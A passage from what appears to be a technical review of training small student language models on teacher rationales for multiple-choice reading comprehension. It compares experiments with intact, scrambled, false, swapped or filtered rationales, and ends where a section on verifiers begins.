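| Multiple-choice reading | 497 | 21.1 |

But longer rationales also give the student more chances to make a mistake while writing, so the pattern can't show which explanation is right.

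A newer experiment suggests that the tiny weight on the answer is not always a problem. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs and have no options. Their students reasoned before answering, and the training loss had an adjustable extra weight on the answer, α:

L = (1 − α) · (average over all tokens) + α · (average over answer tokens).

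The student scored 59.2% with α = 0, the ordinary average. It scored 58.4% with α = 0.15, which would give about 16% of the weight to a one-token answer after 100 tokens of reasoning, and 53.5% with α = 0.9. But a small extra weight on the answer raised the score from 65.2% to 68.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar dataset that the student had not trained on.

The two sets of results are compatible. When a student model writes its reasoning first, the reasoning usually reveals the answer, so the final step is easy to learn even if training gives it little weight. Shi and colleagues' best students did not have this help, because they chose an answer letter directly from the passage.

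### Misreading more often than bad logic

To find out why reasoning hurt, Shi and colleagues looked at questions that a 7B student trained with separate losses got right when it answered directly but wrong when it reasoned first. They took 200 cases from each of two tasks, stance and multiple-choice reading. Annotators sorted the errors into four types (understanding, logic, context and language) and found that most were errors of understanding.

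In one multiple-choice item, a woman asks a man when his company finishes work. He says that it finishes at 4:30 on Thursdays and 5:00 on other days, but that he isn't sure about weekends if there is overtime. The question is when he finishes on Saturdays, and the label is "Uncertain". The student reasoned that the man was unsure only about overtime, so without overtime Saturday must end at 5:00 like the other days.

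The student model made a plainer misreading on a stance item, where a comment about a ban on motorcycles and electric bikes read, "Support, was hit by an electric cycle on the sidewalk." The model took this as support for riding electric bikes on the sidewalk and concluded that the writer opposed the ban. Its later steps follow well enough from that first mistake.

Shi and colleagues argue that a student model that answers directly can rely on just the key parts of the text, while one that writes a rationale works through the whole passage and may make a mistake about a part it didn't need.

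Misreading and bad logic are hard to separate, though. The definition of an understanding error includes misapplied common sense, and the Saturday case could just as well count as a faulty inference. The sample also leaves out every question that was answered correctly with reasoning but incorrectly without it. It can show how reasoning fails, but judging the trade-off would require counting those questions too.

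### Gains on tasks the student has not seen

Rationales look better when students are tested on a new kind of task. Shi and colleagues also trained students on all their data except one kind of task, then tested them on that task with direct answers. Training with separate losses beat label-only training on all four held-out tasks at each of the three sizes they tried. The 0.5B student's score for extracting answers rose from 28.2 to 39.4.

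The gains on multiple-choice reading were much smaller. Scores rose from 43.6 to 44.2 for the 0.5B student, from 56.7 to 59.2 for the 1.8B student and from 72.6 to 73.1 for the 7B student, and each figure comes from a single run. Shi and colleagues say their students rival models ten times larger, which holds for extracting answers and for stance but not for multiple-choice reading, where a 72B model without this training scored 84.6. Multiple-choice reading was the held-out task, but it was not completely new to the students, because the stance data includes ReCO, whose items have a passage, a question and a few options.

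The held-out 7B students could also explain answers, and annotators judged their rationales about as good as those of the teacher, Hunyuan-turbo. In one printed example, though, the student rejected an option for the wrong reason. The option says that tea grows in a district of Shanghai. The student dismissed it as unrelated to the question's context, but the passage contradicts it by saying that Shanghai does not produce tea.

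The CoT Collection gives further evidence on unseen tasks, though not on reading comprehension. Kim and colleagues used it to fine-tune Flan-T5, a model that had already trained on a much larger set of tasks, mostly without rationales. They tested it on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks such as tracking shuffled objects and judging formal arguments. These are the average scores:

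| Model | Reasons first | Answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 34.06 | 37.14 |
| After training on rationales | 38.40 | 36.18 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 38.57 | 40.99 |
| After training on rationales | 42.20 | 42.56 |

When the models reasoned first, the 3B model gained 4.34 points and the 11B model gained 3.63. Kim and colleagues give the 11B model's gain as 2.60, but that is the gain in the average of the two columns.

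Both gains are measured against a low baseline. Flan-T5 often wrote no rationale when asked for one, so Kim and colleagues forced it to produce at least eight tokens. Flan-T5 scored best when it answered directly, and rationale training improved on those scores by only about 1.3 points for the 3B model and 1.6 for the 11B model. The comparison also does not include a Flan-T5 model trained for equally long on the same questions with labels alone, so some of the gain could come from the extra training.

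Three of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks resemble LogiQA. They are logical-deduction tasks that give clues about the order of three, five or seven objects and ask which option follows. After training on rationales, the 11B model became less accurate on all three when it reasoned before answering. With three objects, its accuracy fell from 66.4% to 55.4%. Its accuracy when answering directly barely changed.

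Kim and colleagues also adapted models to four legal and medical datasets with only 64 training examples each. For the original Flan-T5, training with rationales gave about the same average accuracy as training on labels alone, or slightly less. At 11B, the model scored 65.21 with rationales and 66.59 with labels alone. The version that had already trained on the CoT Collection reached 68.96 with rationales. Models of this kind may need to train on many rationales across many tasks before they can benefit from a few more. In another test, on BIG-Bench Hard, training on 10,000 rationales spread over all 1,060 tasks worked better than training on 180,000 from nine datasets.

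### Students that already reason

Flan-T5 and Qwen1.5 are old models with little training in reasoning. Qwen3, which Li and colleagues used, reasons readily, and in their experiments label-only training did harm that the test on the trained task would not have revealed. They trained on MuSiQue and also tested on 300 questions from QuALITY, the multiple-choice dataset of long stories that Parrish and colleagues used in their debate experiments. For Qwen3-8B, the results in percent were:

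| Training on MuSiQue | MuSiQue | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 62.3 |
| Labels only | 56.2 | 52.3 |
| The student's own rationales | 42.6 | 62.7 |
| Edited rationales | 58.4 | 64.0 |

Training on labels alone beat training on the student's own rationales by almost 14 points on the trained task, but it lowered the student's QuALITY score by 10 points. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA instead, and when they used the smaller Qwen3-4B. Each QuALITY score is based on 300 questions, so it is uncertain by about 5 points either way. The drop after label-only training is therefore probably real, but the differences among the other three rows could be noise.

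The second and third rows differ in their training questions as well as in the presence of rationales. Li and colleagues kept only the student's rationales that ended in the right answer, which left 1,466 of the 4,000 training questions, all of which the student could already solve. The label-only student trained on all 4,000, which would help explain its lead on MuSiQue. Label-only training also taught the student to answer immediately. A model that is used to reasoning may do badly when it stops, so the label-only result on QuALITY may not reflect any damage to the student's ability to read.

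For the last row, Qwen3-14B edited the student's attempts using the evidence in the paragraphs. Li and colleagues gave it the right answer only when the attempt had failed. They then ran a frozen copy of the student on each version and kept the version that led the copy to assign the right answer the highest probability. If no version of a failed attempt led the copy to the right answer, they trained on the question with its label alone. Training on the resulting rationales matched or slightly beat label-only training on MuSiQue, without the loss on QuALITY.

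Rationales also require more computing, because the student has to process and write more text. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard and Gisserot-Boukhlef (2025) accounted for this difference. They had one teacher answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, trained students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on each version, and tested them on 18 benchmarks. For the same amount of computing, reasoning gave the best accuracy only on open-ended tasks, and only for students of at least 7 billion parameters. On multiple-choice tasks, it was better to use that computing to train on ordinary answers, for instance with a larger student. Including reasoning in only 25% to 50% of the training data gave most of the accuracy gain with less computing.

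When reasoning raises a student model's multiple-choice score, the model may not be reading any better. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compares 27 models on 15 question-answering benchmarks, with and without showing them the options while they reason. Models built for reasoning were especially good at exploiting the options, and making the wrong options harder to rule out did not reliably prevent this.

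The effect of rationales can differ even between students of the same size. In *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025), which covers questions about the condition of industrial equipment, removing the rationales from the training data lowered Llama-3.1-8B's performance by 5.2% but slightly improved Ministral-8B's. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that stronger models trained on mathematics or code learned reasoning that carried over to other subjects, while weaker ones mostly learned to be long-winded. That would fit the results for the small Qwen1.5 students, which lost the most when they had to write before answering.

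### Why a loss need not come from errors

Training with rationales instead of answers alone gives the student more text to learn, reduces the label's weight, and may require the student to write its own rationale at test time. Any of these changes could lower its score even if every rationale were sound. This problem also affects the label-only comparisons for CREST and in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025), which keeps the training settings the same with and without rationales.

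Bad rationales may still have contributed to Shi and colleagues' results. They discarded rationales that ended in the wrong answer and rewrote the about 0.5% that revealed that the teacher had seen the label. Neither step would catch a rationale that argues badly for the right option.

How the teacher wrote the rationales may also matter. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strong reasoning models became much less accurate on problems with checkable answers after training on rationales they had written with the answer in view, even though those rationales reached the correct answer. The harm came mainly from the instruction to argue towards the answer, and less from seeing the answer. Shi and colleagues gave their teacher a similar instruction, asking for the reasoning process "that leads to" the label.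 Their student models were weaker and their tasks were different, so the size of any such effect in their study is unknown.

Li and colleagues propose a stricter measure of how much a student model learns from rationales. They would train the same student twice on the same questions, in the same order and for the same number of steps, once with the rationales and once with them deleted, and take the difference in score. This would remove the problem of the 1,466 questions, though their own main comparisons don't meet this standard. The difference would still combine the benefit of having a rationale with the harm from its errors.

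Separating those two requires comparing students trained on better rationales with students trained on worse ones. Li and colleagues did this in one of their control experiments. They kept the questions the same but replaced the repaired attempts with the student's original failed ones, each followed by the correct answer. The score on MuSiQue barely changed, from 58.4% to 57.7%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which the student had not trained on, it fell from 68.6% to 62.6%.

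## Training on deliberately damaged or naturally poor rationales

To measure how errors in rationales affect a student model, researchers can retrain it from the same starting point on the same questions and labels, changing only the rationales. Any change in the score beyond random variation between runs must then come from the rationales.

Researchers have damaged rationales by scrambling the words, putting false steps before a right answer, or changing the answer itself. Bad rationales ruined the student models in some experiments but did little harm in others. The experiments in this section only approximate multiple-choice reading comprehension, since they generally have either a passage or a list of options, but not both.

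### Scrambled words

Wadhwa and colleagues used three multiple-choice datasets without passages: CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and QuaRel, which has two-option questions about physical comparisons. The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, was given the label before it wrote each rationale. The students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, which are small and old by current standards.

One question asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster. The original rationale says that bodybuilders tend to be stronger. The scrambled version has the same words but begins "Baseball a faster throw to ability greater a into translate". These are the results on CommonsenseQA, in percent:

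| Training target | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 63.11 | 67.77 | 68.53 |
| Rationale, then label | 67.20 | 70.83 | 70.61 |
| Scrambled rationale, then label | 34.56 | 19.37 | 25.80 |
| Label, then rationale | 70.92 | 72.56 | 72.64 |
| Label, then scrambled rationale | 69.56 | 72.19 | 71.13 |

The other two datasets show the same pattern. Scrambling the rationales lowered rationale-first students' scores by at least 24 points in all nine combinations of student and dataset, but never lowered answer-first students' scores by more than 3. Answer-first students trained on scrambled text also beat label-only students every time, whereas Shi and colleagues' answer-first students, trained on intact rationales, did worse than label-only students.

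Scores probably collapsed partly because the students sometimes gave no answer at all. Guessing would score 50% on QuaRel, but the three rationale-first students scored 32.9%, 45.3% and 20.5% after training on scrambled text. A student that reasoned badly but still gave an answer should score higher than that. Wadhwa and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced many of the words with a mask symbol. Students that had to write the rationale first often produced mask symbols until they reached the length limit.

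### Why position matters

A rationale-first student that has learned to write nonsense has to base its answer on that nonsense. An answer-first student avoids this problem because it answers before writing the rationale. Wadhwa and colleagues similarly hypothesize that a rationale-first student has to learn to write coherently as well as to answer, while an answer-first student can use the rationale as extra supervision.

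Copying the answer from the rationale may make the damage worse. The baseball rationale opens with "The answer is B", and the letter remains after scrambling. During training, a rationale-first student can therefore predict the label by finding that letter, without learning much about the question. At test time, it has to generate the letter itself as part of its own scrambled rationale.

That opening also makes the comparison between the two formats less clear. A student model that learns to begin its rationale with "The answer is B" gives an answer before any explanation, even though the official answer comes last.

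Masking words in the rationales had a similar but more gradual effect. Masking up to about 20% of the words made little difference, whether the rationale came before or after the answer. With 60% masked, rationale-first students did worse than label-only students. Answer-first students kept some advantage over label-only students until more than 60% of the words were masked, after which the two did about equally well.

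Students trained to give the answer before the rationale evidently benefit from the rationale's individual words. Wadhwa and colleagues used a gradient-based measure to pick the 15 tokens in each rationale that most influenced the answer. The full rationales averaged 36 tokens. Training on the label followed by those 15 tokens gave accuracies on CommonsenseQA of 71.3% for GPT-2, 74.8% for Phi-1.5 and 73.9% for Gemma, slightly higher than training with the full rationales. Shuffling the 15 tokens barely changed accuracy. But using 15 words chosen only for their similarity to the answer gave almost no improvement over training on the label alone.

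The results from scrambled rationales are only weak evidence that factual errors do little harm. Scrambling removes the grammar but keeps the relevant vocabulary, while a false sentence can keep both. An answer-first student might learn roughly the same thing from a false sentence as from a true one with similar words, but scrambling doesn't test that.

### False steps before a right answer

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* tests false statements directly, on questions that have a passage but no options. A simple program wrote each rationale in two steps, first naming the type of question and then quoting the fact that answers it. For the false version, the researchers chose a wrong type and a wrong fact but kept the right answer. CoTemp QA asks what else was true of someone during a given period, MARCO contains real search queries with web passages, and bAbI uses short artificial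 stories. The scores are percentages of right answers:

| Dataset | Student | Label only | Correct steps | False steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
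| bAbI | Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Students trained on false steps outscored those trained on correct ones in three of the seven rows, one of them by just three questions out of 376. In the other four rows, they scored between about 3 and 8 points lower. The researchers fairly conclude that correct steps don't necessarily improve answers, but the results don't show that false steps are harmless, especially since the largest student did worse with them.

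One example may help explain the small students' results on CoTemp QA. The question asks where Morus Hasratyan worked while also working for Haigazian University. The small Llama student trained on false steps cited a job at a Royal Air Force college that was several years too early, then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia". It seems to have learned to look for the answer in the passage rather than rely on the fact it quotes. A student trained on correct steps learns to rely on that fact, so it answers incorrectly whenever it quotes the wrong one.

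That account would also explain why these students did so much better than Wadhwa and colleagues' rationale-first students. Scrambled rationales still contain the answer, so they encourage a student to depend on them, while consistently false rationales teach it to ignore them.

On MARCO, student models trained on false steps quoted the right part of the text more often than those trained on correct steps (52.5% against 40.6% for Qwen). Either the false examples were not very effective at teaching the models to quote the wrong part, or the scoring was lenient.

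### Rationales from a different problem

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment of this kind on mazes. Their rationales were records of A\*, a standard search algorithm that lists each square it considers and the estimated length of a path through it. To damage the data, they kept each maze's correct path as the answer but swapped in the record from a different maze, which looked normal but was irrelevant to the problem.

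They trained a model of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. On new mazes of the same type, the model found a valid path 10.0% of the time after training on paths alone, 79.9% with correct records and 83.3% with swapped ones. With a second type of maze, the rates were 56.2% with correct records and 89.1% with swapped ones. Swapped records also gave better results in a repeat from a different random start.

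These students knew nothing except mazes, though. Developers normally fine-tune a model that can already read, so the follow-up with Qwen3-8B is more relevant. It trained on 50,000 mazes of the first type, called Wilson, with the search records written as English sentences. The researchers tested it on five types, and the table gives the percentage of valid paths:

| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
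|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct records | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped records | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Valmeekam and colleagues call this largely consistent with the small model's results, but I read it differently. Training on swapped records gave lower scores than training on correct ones for all five maze types, by more than 20 points on the depth-first mazes, and lower scores than training without records for four. As the researchers note, Qwen may have trained on mazes before, which would help explain its high scores when trained on paths alone.

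Real training sets mix good rationales with bad ones, so their experiment with partial swapping may be the most useful. They trained the small model on 50,000 Wilson mazes and varied the share of swapped records. As the share rose, accuracy first fell, then recovered to match or exceed the result with correct records. Accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the records swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters.

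Valmeekam and colleagues take this to mean that consistency matters more than correctness. The result also fits the idea that student models learn how much to rely on the records. A student can learn to ignore the records if all of them are irrelevant, but if only a quarter are, relying on them still helps. A reading dataset in which one rationale in ten misstates the passage would be closer to the second case. The percentages from mazes should not be applied to reading, but it would be unwise to assume that a few errors do less harm than many.

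### Wrong numbers and broken arguments

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of false details and broken arguments in mathematics training solutions in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. Training on intact solutions raised the model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 54.2% to 66.3%.

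Replacing half the digits with random ones lowered the score only to 64.2%, and replacing 70% lowered it to 62.0%, so statements such as "1+1=3" evidently did little harm at these levels. Replacing every digit lowered the score to 2.7%.

They also had another model divide the solutions into steps, then reordered the steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other problems. They left the short write-up at the end of each solution unchanged.

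| Share of steps affected | Reordered | Deleted | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 62.3 | 62.3 | 63.7 |
| 67% | 57.2 | 53.5 | 52.0 |
| 100% | 56.1 | 49.5 | 44.5 |

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of each step matters little. The contrast is clear at the heavier levels of damage, but at 33%, breaking the structure lowered scores by about 3 to 4 points, roughly as much as the milder forms of damage to content did. Small differences in the average mean little, because one of the benchmarks has only 30 problems, and one more correct answer on it raises the average by 0.8 points.

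The student models trained on reordered steps learned the style of reasoning but not the substance. More than 92% of their responses began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", which makes sense only after an earlier step. Models trained on replaced steps sometimes wrote "Case 2" without a Case 1.

The flawed library rationale has both a false detail, the claim that loans fell on other days, and a missing step, who the evening borrowers were. If the mathematics results carried over, the missing step would be the more serious fault. Missing steps were also what Golovneva and colleagues' annotators found most often in GPT-3's rationales. But the comparison is loose, because the mathematics rationales were long solutions with false starts and self-correction, and the student was a strong model that already solved 84.8% of one benchmark. That model may have needed to learn only to reason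 at greater length, which did not require accurate arithmetic. A false detail could do more harm to a small student that relies on its training rationales to learn which evidence supports which option.

### Wrong final answers

Li, Cao and colleagues also trained on the same number of solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and the average fell by just 3.2 points, to 63.1%. This experiment doesn't hold the labels fixed. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the final answer, because a solution that ends in a wrong answer usually contains an earlier mistake.

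The corresponding experiment in *Fine-Tuned Thoughts*, which used multiple-choice questions about industrial equipment, had a very different result. The researchers paired rationales with wrong final answers that did not follow from them. The figures are the percentages of questions for which the student selected the right option and no other:

| Student | Before training | Matching answers | Mismatched answers |
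|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.1 | 51.1 | 37.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 26.4 | 44.0 | 22.7 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 38.1 | 14.3 |

All three student models scored lower after training than before. The drops range from 13.3 points for Llama to 23.8 for Granite, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 21.4. The researchers infer that students learn the consistency between reasoning and outcome as well as the reasoning itself.

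A simpler explanation is that the students learned wrong answers. Random guessing would score about 27.5% on this mix of two- to five-option questions. Ministral and Granite scored lower, as expected if they had learned to choose wrong options, though responses that named several options also lowered their scores. The paper doesn't include a control trained on the same wrong answers without rationales, which would have shown how much of the drop was due to the mismatch.

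The mismatch is also the reverse of the one that answer-shown generation tends to produce, which is wrong reasoning with a right answer. Li, Shi and colleagues trained on a closer match, failed attempts each followed by the correct answer, and these lowered scores by far fewer points than the wrong answers did here.

### Poor rationales that people wrote

Deliberate damage is easy to control but may not resemble the mistakes in real data. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) compared two existing sets of human rationales for CommonsenseQA. CoS-E's explanations are brief and often useless. ECQA, a later and more careful collection, uses the same questions and gives reasons for the right option and against the others.

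According to the abstract, 88% of ECQA's rationales gave readers useful background knowledge, while 93% of CoS-E's did not. The introduction gives the useful shares as 93% for ECQA and 12% for CoS-E, so the 88% and 93% figures were probably swapped in one of the two places. When annotators compared the sets on 120 questions, they found background knowledge in 85.8% of the ECQA rationales and 30.0% of the CoS-E ones. One of the researchers then sorted all 1,221 CoS-E rationales in the development set and found background knowledge in only 11.5%.

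ECQA is clearly the better set, but the ratings also depended on what the annotators were comparing. When the alternative was a rationale written by T5-base, a small model, ECQA's share on the same 120 questions fell to 62.6% and CoS-E's rose to 45.8%.

Sun and colleagues trained T5-base to choose an answer after reading the question, the options and a rationale. This differs from the training formats described earlier, because the student reads a rationale and never has to write one. They also had T5-base generate rationales after training on each human set. The table shows accuracy in percent for students that trained with a rationale for every question:

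| Rationales in training | Tested on the question alone | Tested with a human rationale | Tested with a generated rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 46.1 (CoS-E), 55.0 (ECQA) | |
| CoS-E, human | 48.2 | 78.5 | |
| CoS-E, generated | | 76.7 | 43.9 |
| ECQA, human | 38.1 | 96.6 | |
| ECQA, generated | | 93.4 | 44.6 |

Much of ECQA's large advantage in the third column comes from answer leakage. Annotators who saw only the rationale could name the right option for 78% of ECQA's questions and 43% of CoS-E's. Without a rationale at test time, the student trained on ECQA did worse than the one trained on CoS-E, and both did worse than a student trained without rationales. Students seem to have learned less about answering without rationales when their training rationales gave away the answer more often.

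Sun and colleagues tried to exclude leakage by looking at questions whose CoS-E rationales provide background without revealing the answer. After training with rationales for 5% of the questions, accuracy on this group rose from 40.7% to 59.9%, which they report as a 47% relative improvement. The group has only 59 questions. Accuracy also rose by almost 9 points on questions whose rationales neither gave background nor leaked the answer, so part of the gain probably came from training the model on the extra input format. The 57% improvement they report for ECQA covers its whole test set, including questions whose rationales leak the answer.

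The generated rationales lowered accuracy more when students relied on them at test time than when they were used only for training. Annotators found them less informative than the human ones, and Sun and colleagues conclude that they are a weaker training signal. But with human rationales at test time, students trained on generated text scored only about 2 to 3 points below students trained on human text. The gap was wider, about 4 to 7 points, when only 5% of the training questions had rationales. Accuracy fell to around 44% only when students had to rely on generated rationales during the test, well below the 57.0% that a student could reach from the question alone.

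A rationale-first student is in a similar position at test time, because it relies on a rationale that a small model has just written. Even if bad training rationales do limited harm to what a student otherwise learns, they can still do a great deal of harm if they teach it to write bad rationales and trust them.

Another flaw in ECQA's rationales is that they always discuss the right option first. A student model trained on them in their original order scored 97.8% on rationales in that order but 76.3% when Sun and colleagues shuffled the sentences, so it had partly learned to choose whichever option was discussed first. Developers who ask a teacher model to defend the label and then eliminate the other options could create the same shortcut, even if every sentence in the rationales is true.

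### When a stated answer hides the damage

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, May 2026) identified a problem with experiments that damage reasoning and look for a drop in accuracy. If the damaged text still contains "The answer is 24", a model can copy the number without using the steps. Garcia tested models that read a finished solution and did not train any on the damaged text.

Garcia gave models worked solutions to school mathematics problems and varied the correctness of the steps and of the final answer line separately. The table shows how often the model then gave the right answer:

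| Model | Steps | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Right | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Wrong | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | Right | 1.000 | 0.353 |
| Qwen3-8B | Wrong | 0.987 | 0.047 |

Accuracy was 0.95 or above when the steps were bad and the answer line was right, but 0.40 or below when the steps were good and the answer line was wrong. Anyone who damaged only the steps would have concluded that these models hardly needed them.

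The answer line can also make one part of a solution look more important than it is. When Garcia damaged the last third of each solution, which included that line, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 76 points. When Garcia first removed the line from the solutions, the same kind of damage lowered accuracy by 4 points.

Larger models were much harder to mislead. In a related test that paired correct reasoning steps with a wrong answer line, Qwen 2.5-7B never gave the right answer, while Qwen 2.5-32B gave it 94% of the time. The warning therefore applies mainly to small models, which are the models developers most often train as students.

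In several of the training experiments, a student model could learn to copy the answer from the rationale, which would make damage to the steps look less important than it is. The rationale that Wadhwa and colleagues print states the answer outright, most of ECQA's rationales reveal it, and Li, Cao and colleagues left the final write-up intact when they rearranged the steps. Researchers could check for this by deleting every statement of the answer from both the sound and the damaged rationales and training again.

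Garcia also recommends measuring how often the model succeeds without being given any reasoning. Qwen 2.5-3B solved only 6% of the mathematics problems this way, so it needed the worked solutions. In reading comprehension, the model can often answer from the passage alone. It will then probably keep its score however badly the rationale is damaged, so the score would be weak evidence of the rationale's quality.

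## Removing or repairing weak rationales

Developers can remove training rationales they suspect are bad or try to repair them. The usual answer-match filter doesn't remove rationales that argue badly for the right option. In *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024) built a stricter filter called CREST. Their test on ReClor is one of the few filtering experiments on multiple-choice reading comprehension.

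### A question about every option

In CREST, the model is fine-tuned on rationales it generated itself. Llama 3 8B generated sixteen rationales for each of ReClor's 4,638 training questions without the label, with enough randomness to make them differ. About 47% of the rationales (34,520) ended in the right answer.

The same model then judged the options one at a time. Each follow-up prompt contained the passage, the question, the options and the rationale, and asked whether one particular option was the correct answer. For a question with *F* options, CREST keeps a rationale if its final answer is right and

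number of right follow-up answers ≥ *F* − *t*,

where *t* is a tolerance that the researchers choose. With *t* = 0, every follow-up answer must be right. With *t* = *F*, CREST is just an answer-match filter.

The library question has four options, and the right verdicts are no for A, yes for B, and no for C and D. Take the sound and flawed rationales from earlier and add a short one: "Thursday loans rose by a third once the library stayed open later. The answer is B." A model might judge the options like this:

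| Rationale | A | B | C | D | Right follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | no | yes | no | no | 4 |
| Short | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
| Flawed | no | yes | no | no | 4 |

The short rationale loses a point because the rise in loans fits A as well as B. CREST would discard it at *t* = 0 and keep it at *t* = 1, which is appropriate for a rationale that doesn't separate two options. But the flawed rationale probably gets full marks. It correctly rejects A, but for the false reason that loans on other days fell. The follow-ups test the verdict a rationale leads to, which can be right even when the reason is wrong.

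A CommonsenseQA example in Lee and colleagues' paper has the same problem. The question is what you need a connection to in order to share files, and the answer is a computer network. One rationale scored five out of five on the follow-up questions, although it never mentions an electrical circuit, one of the wrong options. Its statement that wires are for telecommunications also gives little reason to reject them. A plainer rationale, which explained that a computer network lets its users share files and printers, scored only three.

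Lee and colleagues report that rationales with wrong final answers scored worse on the follow-ups, and they offer this as evidence that the follow-ups measure quality. But those rationales would score worse even if the follow-ups revealed nothing about the reasoning. If the correct answer is B, a rationale for C leads a model to accept C and reject B, so the model usually gets at least two of the four follow-ups wrong.

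### The effect on ReClor scores

These are the accuracies on ReClor's 1,000 test questions, in percent:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, with examples in the prompt | 55.30 | 58.70 |
| Rationales, answer-match filter only | 64.40 | 66.90 |
| Rationales, follow-up filter added | 66.10 | 67.90 |
| Preference training added | 69.50 | 70.00 |
| Label-only | 77.40 | 81.90 |
| Label-only, then preference training | 79.30 | 83.70 |

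The follow-up filter added 1.7 points for Llama on ReClor, or 17 questions. But the best tolerance there was *t* = 3, which removes only rationales that failed every follow-up, and only 224 of the 34,520 rationales (0.6%) did. Removing so few seems unlikely to explain the whole gain, and some of it is probably chance. The filter helped in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, but it also gave the researchers one more setting to tune.

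The other two datasets, CommonsenseQA and the ARC science questions, provide better evidence, though neither has passages. With the strictest setting, Llama trained on only 42% of its right-answer rationales for CommonsenseQA and 74% of those for ARC, but it still scored higher than when it trained on all of them. The best setting for both was *t* = 2, which removed about 8% of the rationales for CommonsenseQA and 2% for ARC.

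Low follow-up scores can also come from the model doing the checking. A model that accepts every option gets exactly one of four follow-ups right, whatever the rationale. On ReClor, 19% of Llama's right-answer rationales scored exactly one, compared with 47% of Gemma's and 69% of those from Phi-2, a smaller model. These models may have accepted too many options. Three of the four follow-ups concern wrong options, which models handled badly in the RULE test. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives every follow-up the same weight.

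### Training on preferences

CREST's second stage keeps the weaker rationales and uses them for comparison. Each training item is a pair of rationales for the same question, one preferred to the other. In some pairs, the preferred rationale has the right answer and the other doesn't. In the rest, both have the right answer, but the preferred one did better on the follow-ups. The loss for a pair is

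−log σ( β [ log(*p*(*w*) / *p*₀(*w*)) − log(*p*(*l*) / *p*₀(*l*)) ] ),

where *w* is the preferred rationale with its answer and *l* is the other. The student gives them probabilities *p*, and a reference copy of the student gives them *p*₀. σ is the same function as in the contrastive loss for thought-paths, and β, here 0.1, limits how far the student moves from the copy. At the start the two models are identical and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the student makes *w* ten times as likely as before and *l* a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49.

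This stage raised Llama's ReClor score by 3.4 points, twice as much as the filter did. The best mix drew 60% of its pairs from the follow-ups. As that share rose, accuracy went up on ReClor's hard questions and down on the easy ones, which models can often answer from the options alone. Lee and colleagues infer that the follow-up pairs make the student rely less on such shortcuts. That is plausible, and this pattern is better evidence than the overall score that the follow-ups teach something about the passage.

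GPT-4o also rated the students' rationales for 100 ReClor questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Training | Robustness | Correctness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-match filter only | 2.66 | 3.17 | 2.88 |
| Follow-up filter added | 2.92 | 3.28 | 3.29 |
| Preference training, answer pairs only | 2.81 | 3.41 | 3.23 |
| Preference training, both kinds of pair | 2.95 | 3.51 | 3.33 |

"Robustness" means the absence of contradictions and gaps in the logic, and it is the column closest to soundness. "Correctness" is mostly about the final answer. Training on answer pairs alone raised correctness but slightly lowered robustness, as one might expect if rewarding right answers does little to improve the reasoning behind them. But the differences are small for a sample of 100 questions, and even the best student averaged just under 3 for robustness, which the rating instructions define as having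 some logical errors but no significant ones.

On ReClor, label-only training still beat the full CREST method by about 8 points for Llama and 12 for Gemma. On the other two datasets, Llama did slightly better with CREST than with labels alone, while Gemma did worse. As with Shi and colleagues' students, bad rationales alone can't explain the gap on ReClor. Preference training helped even the label-only models, by about 2 points on ReClor.

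### Verifiers that learn from right answers

Developers also use rationales to train verifiers, which are models that score several candidate solutions so that a system can return the best one. They usually train a verifier to give high scores to solutions with right answers. If many of those solutions contain bad reasoning, the verifier may learn to give bad reasoning high scores.

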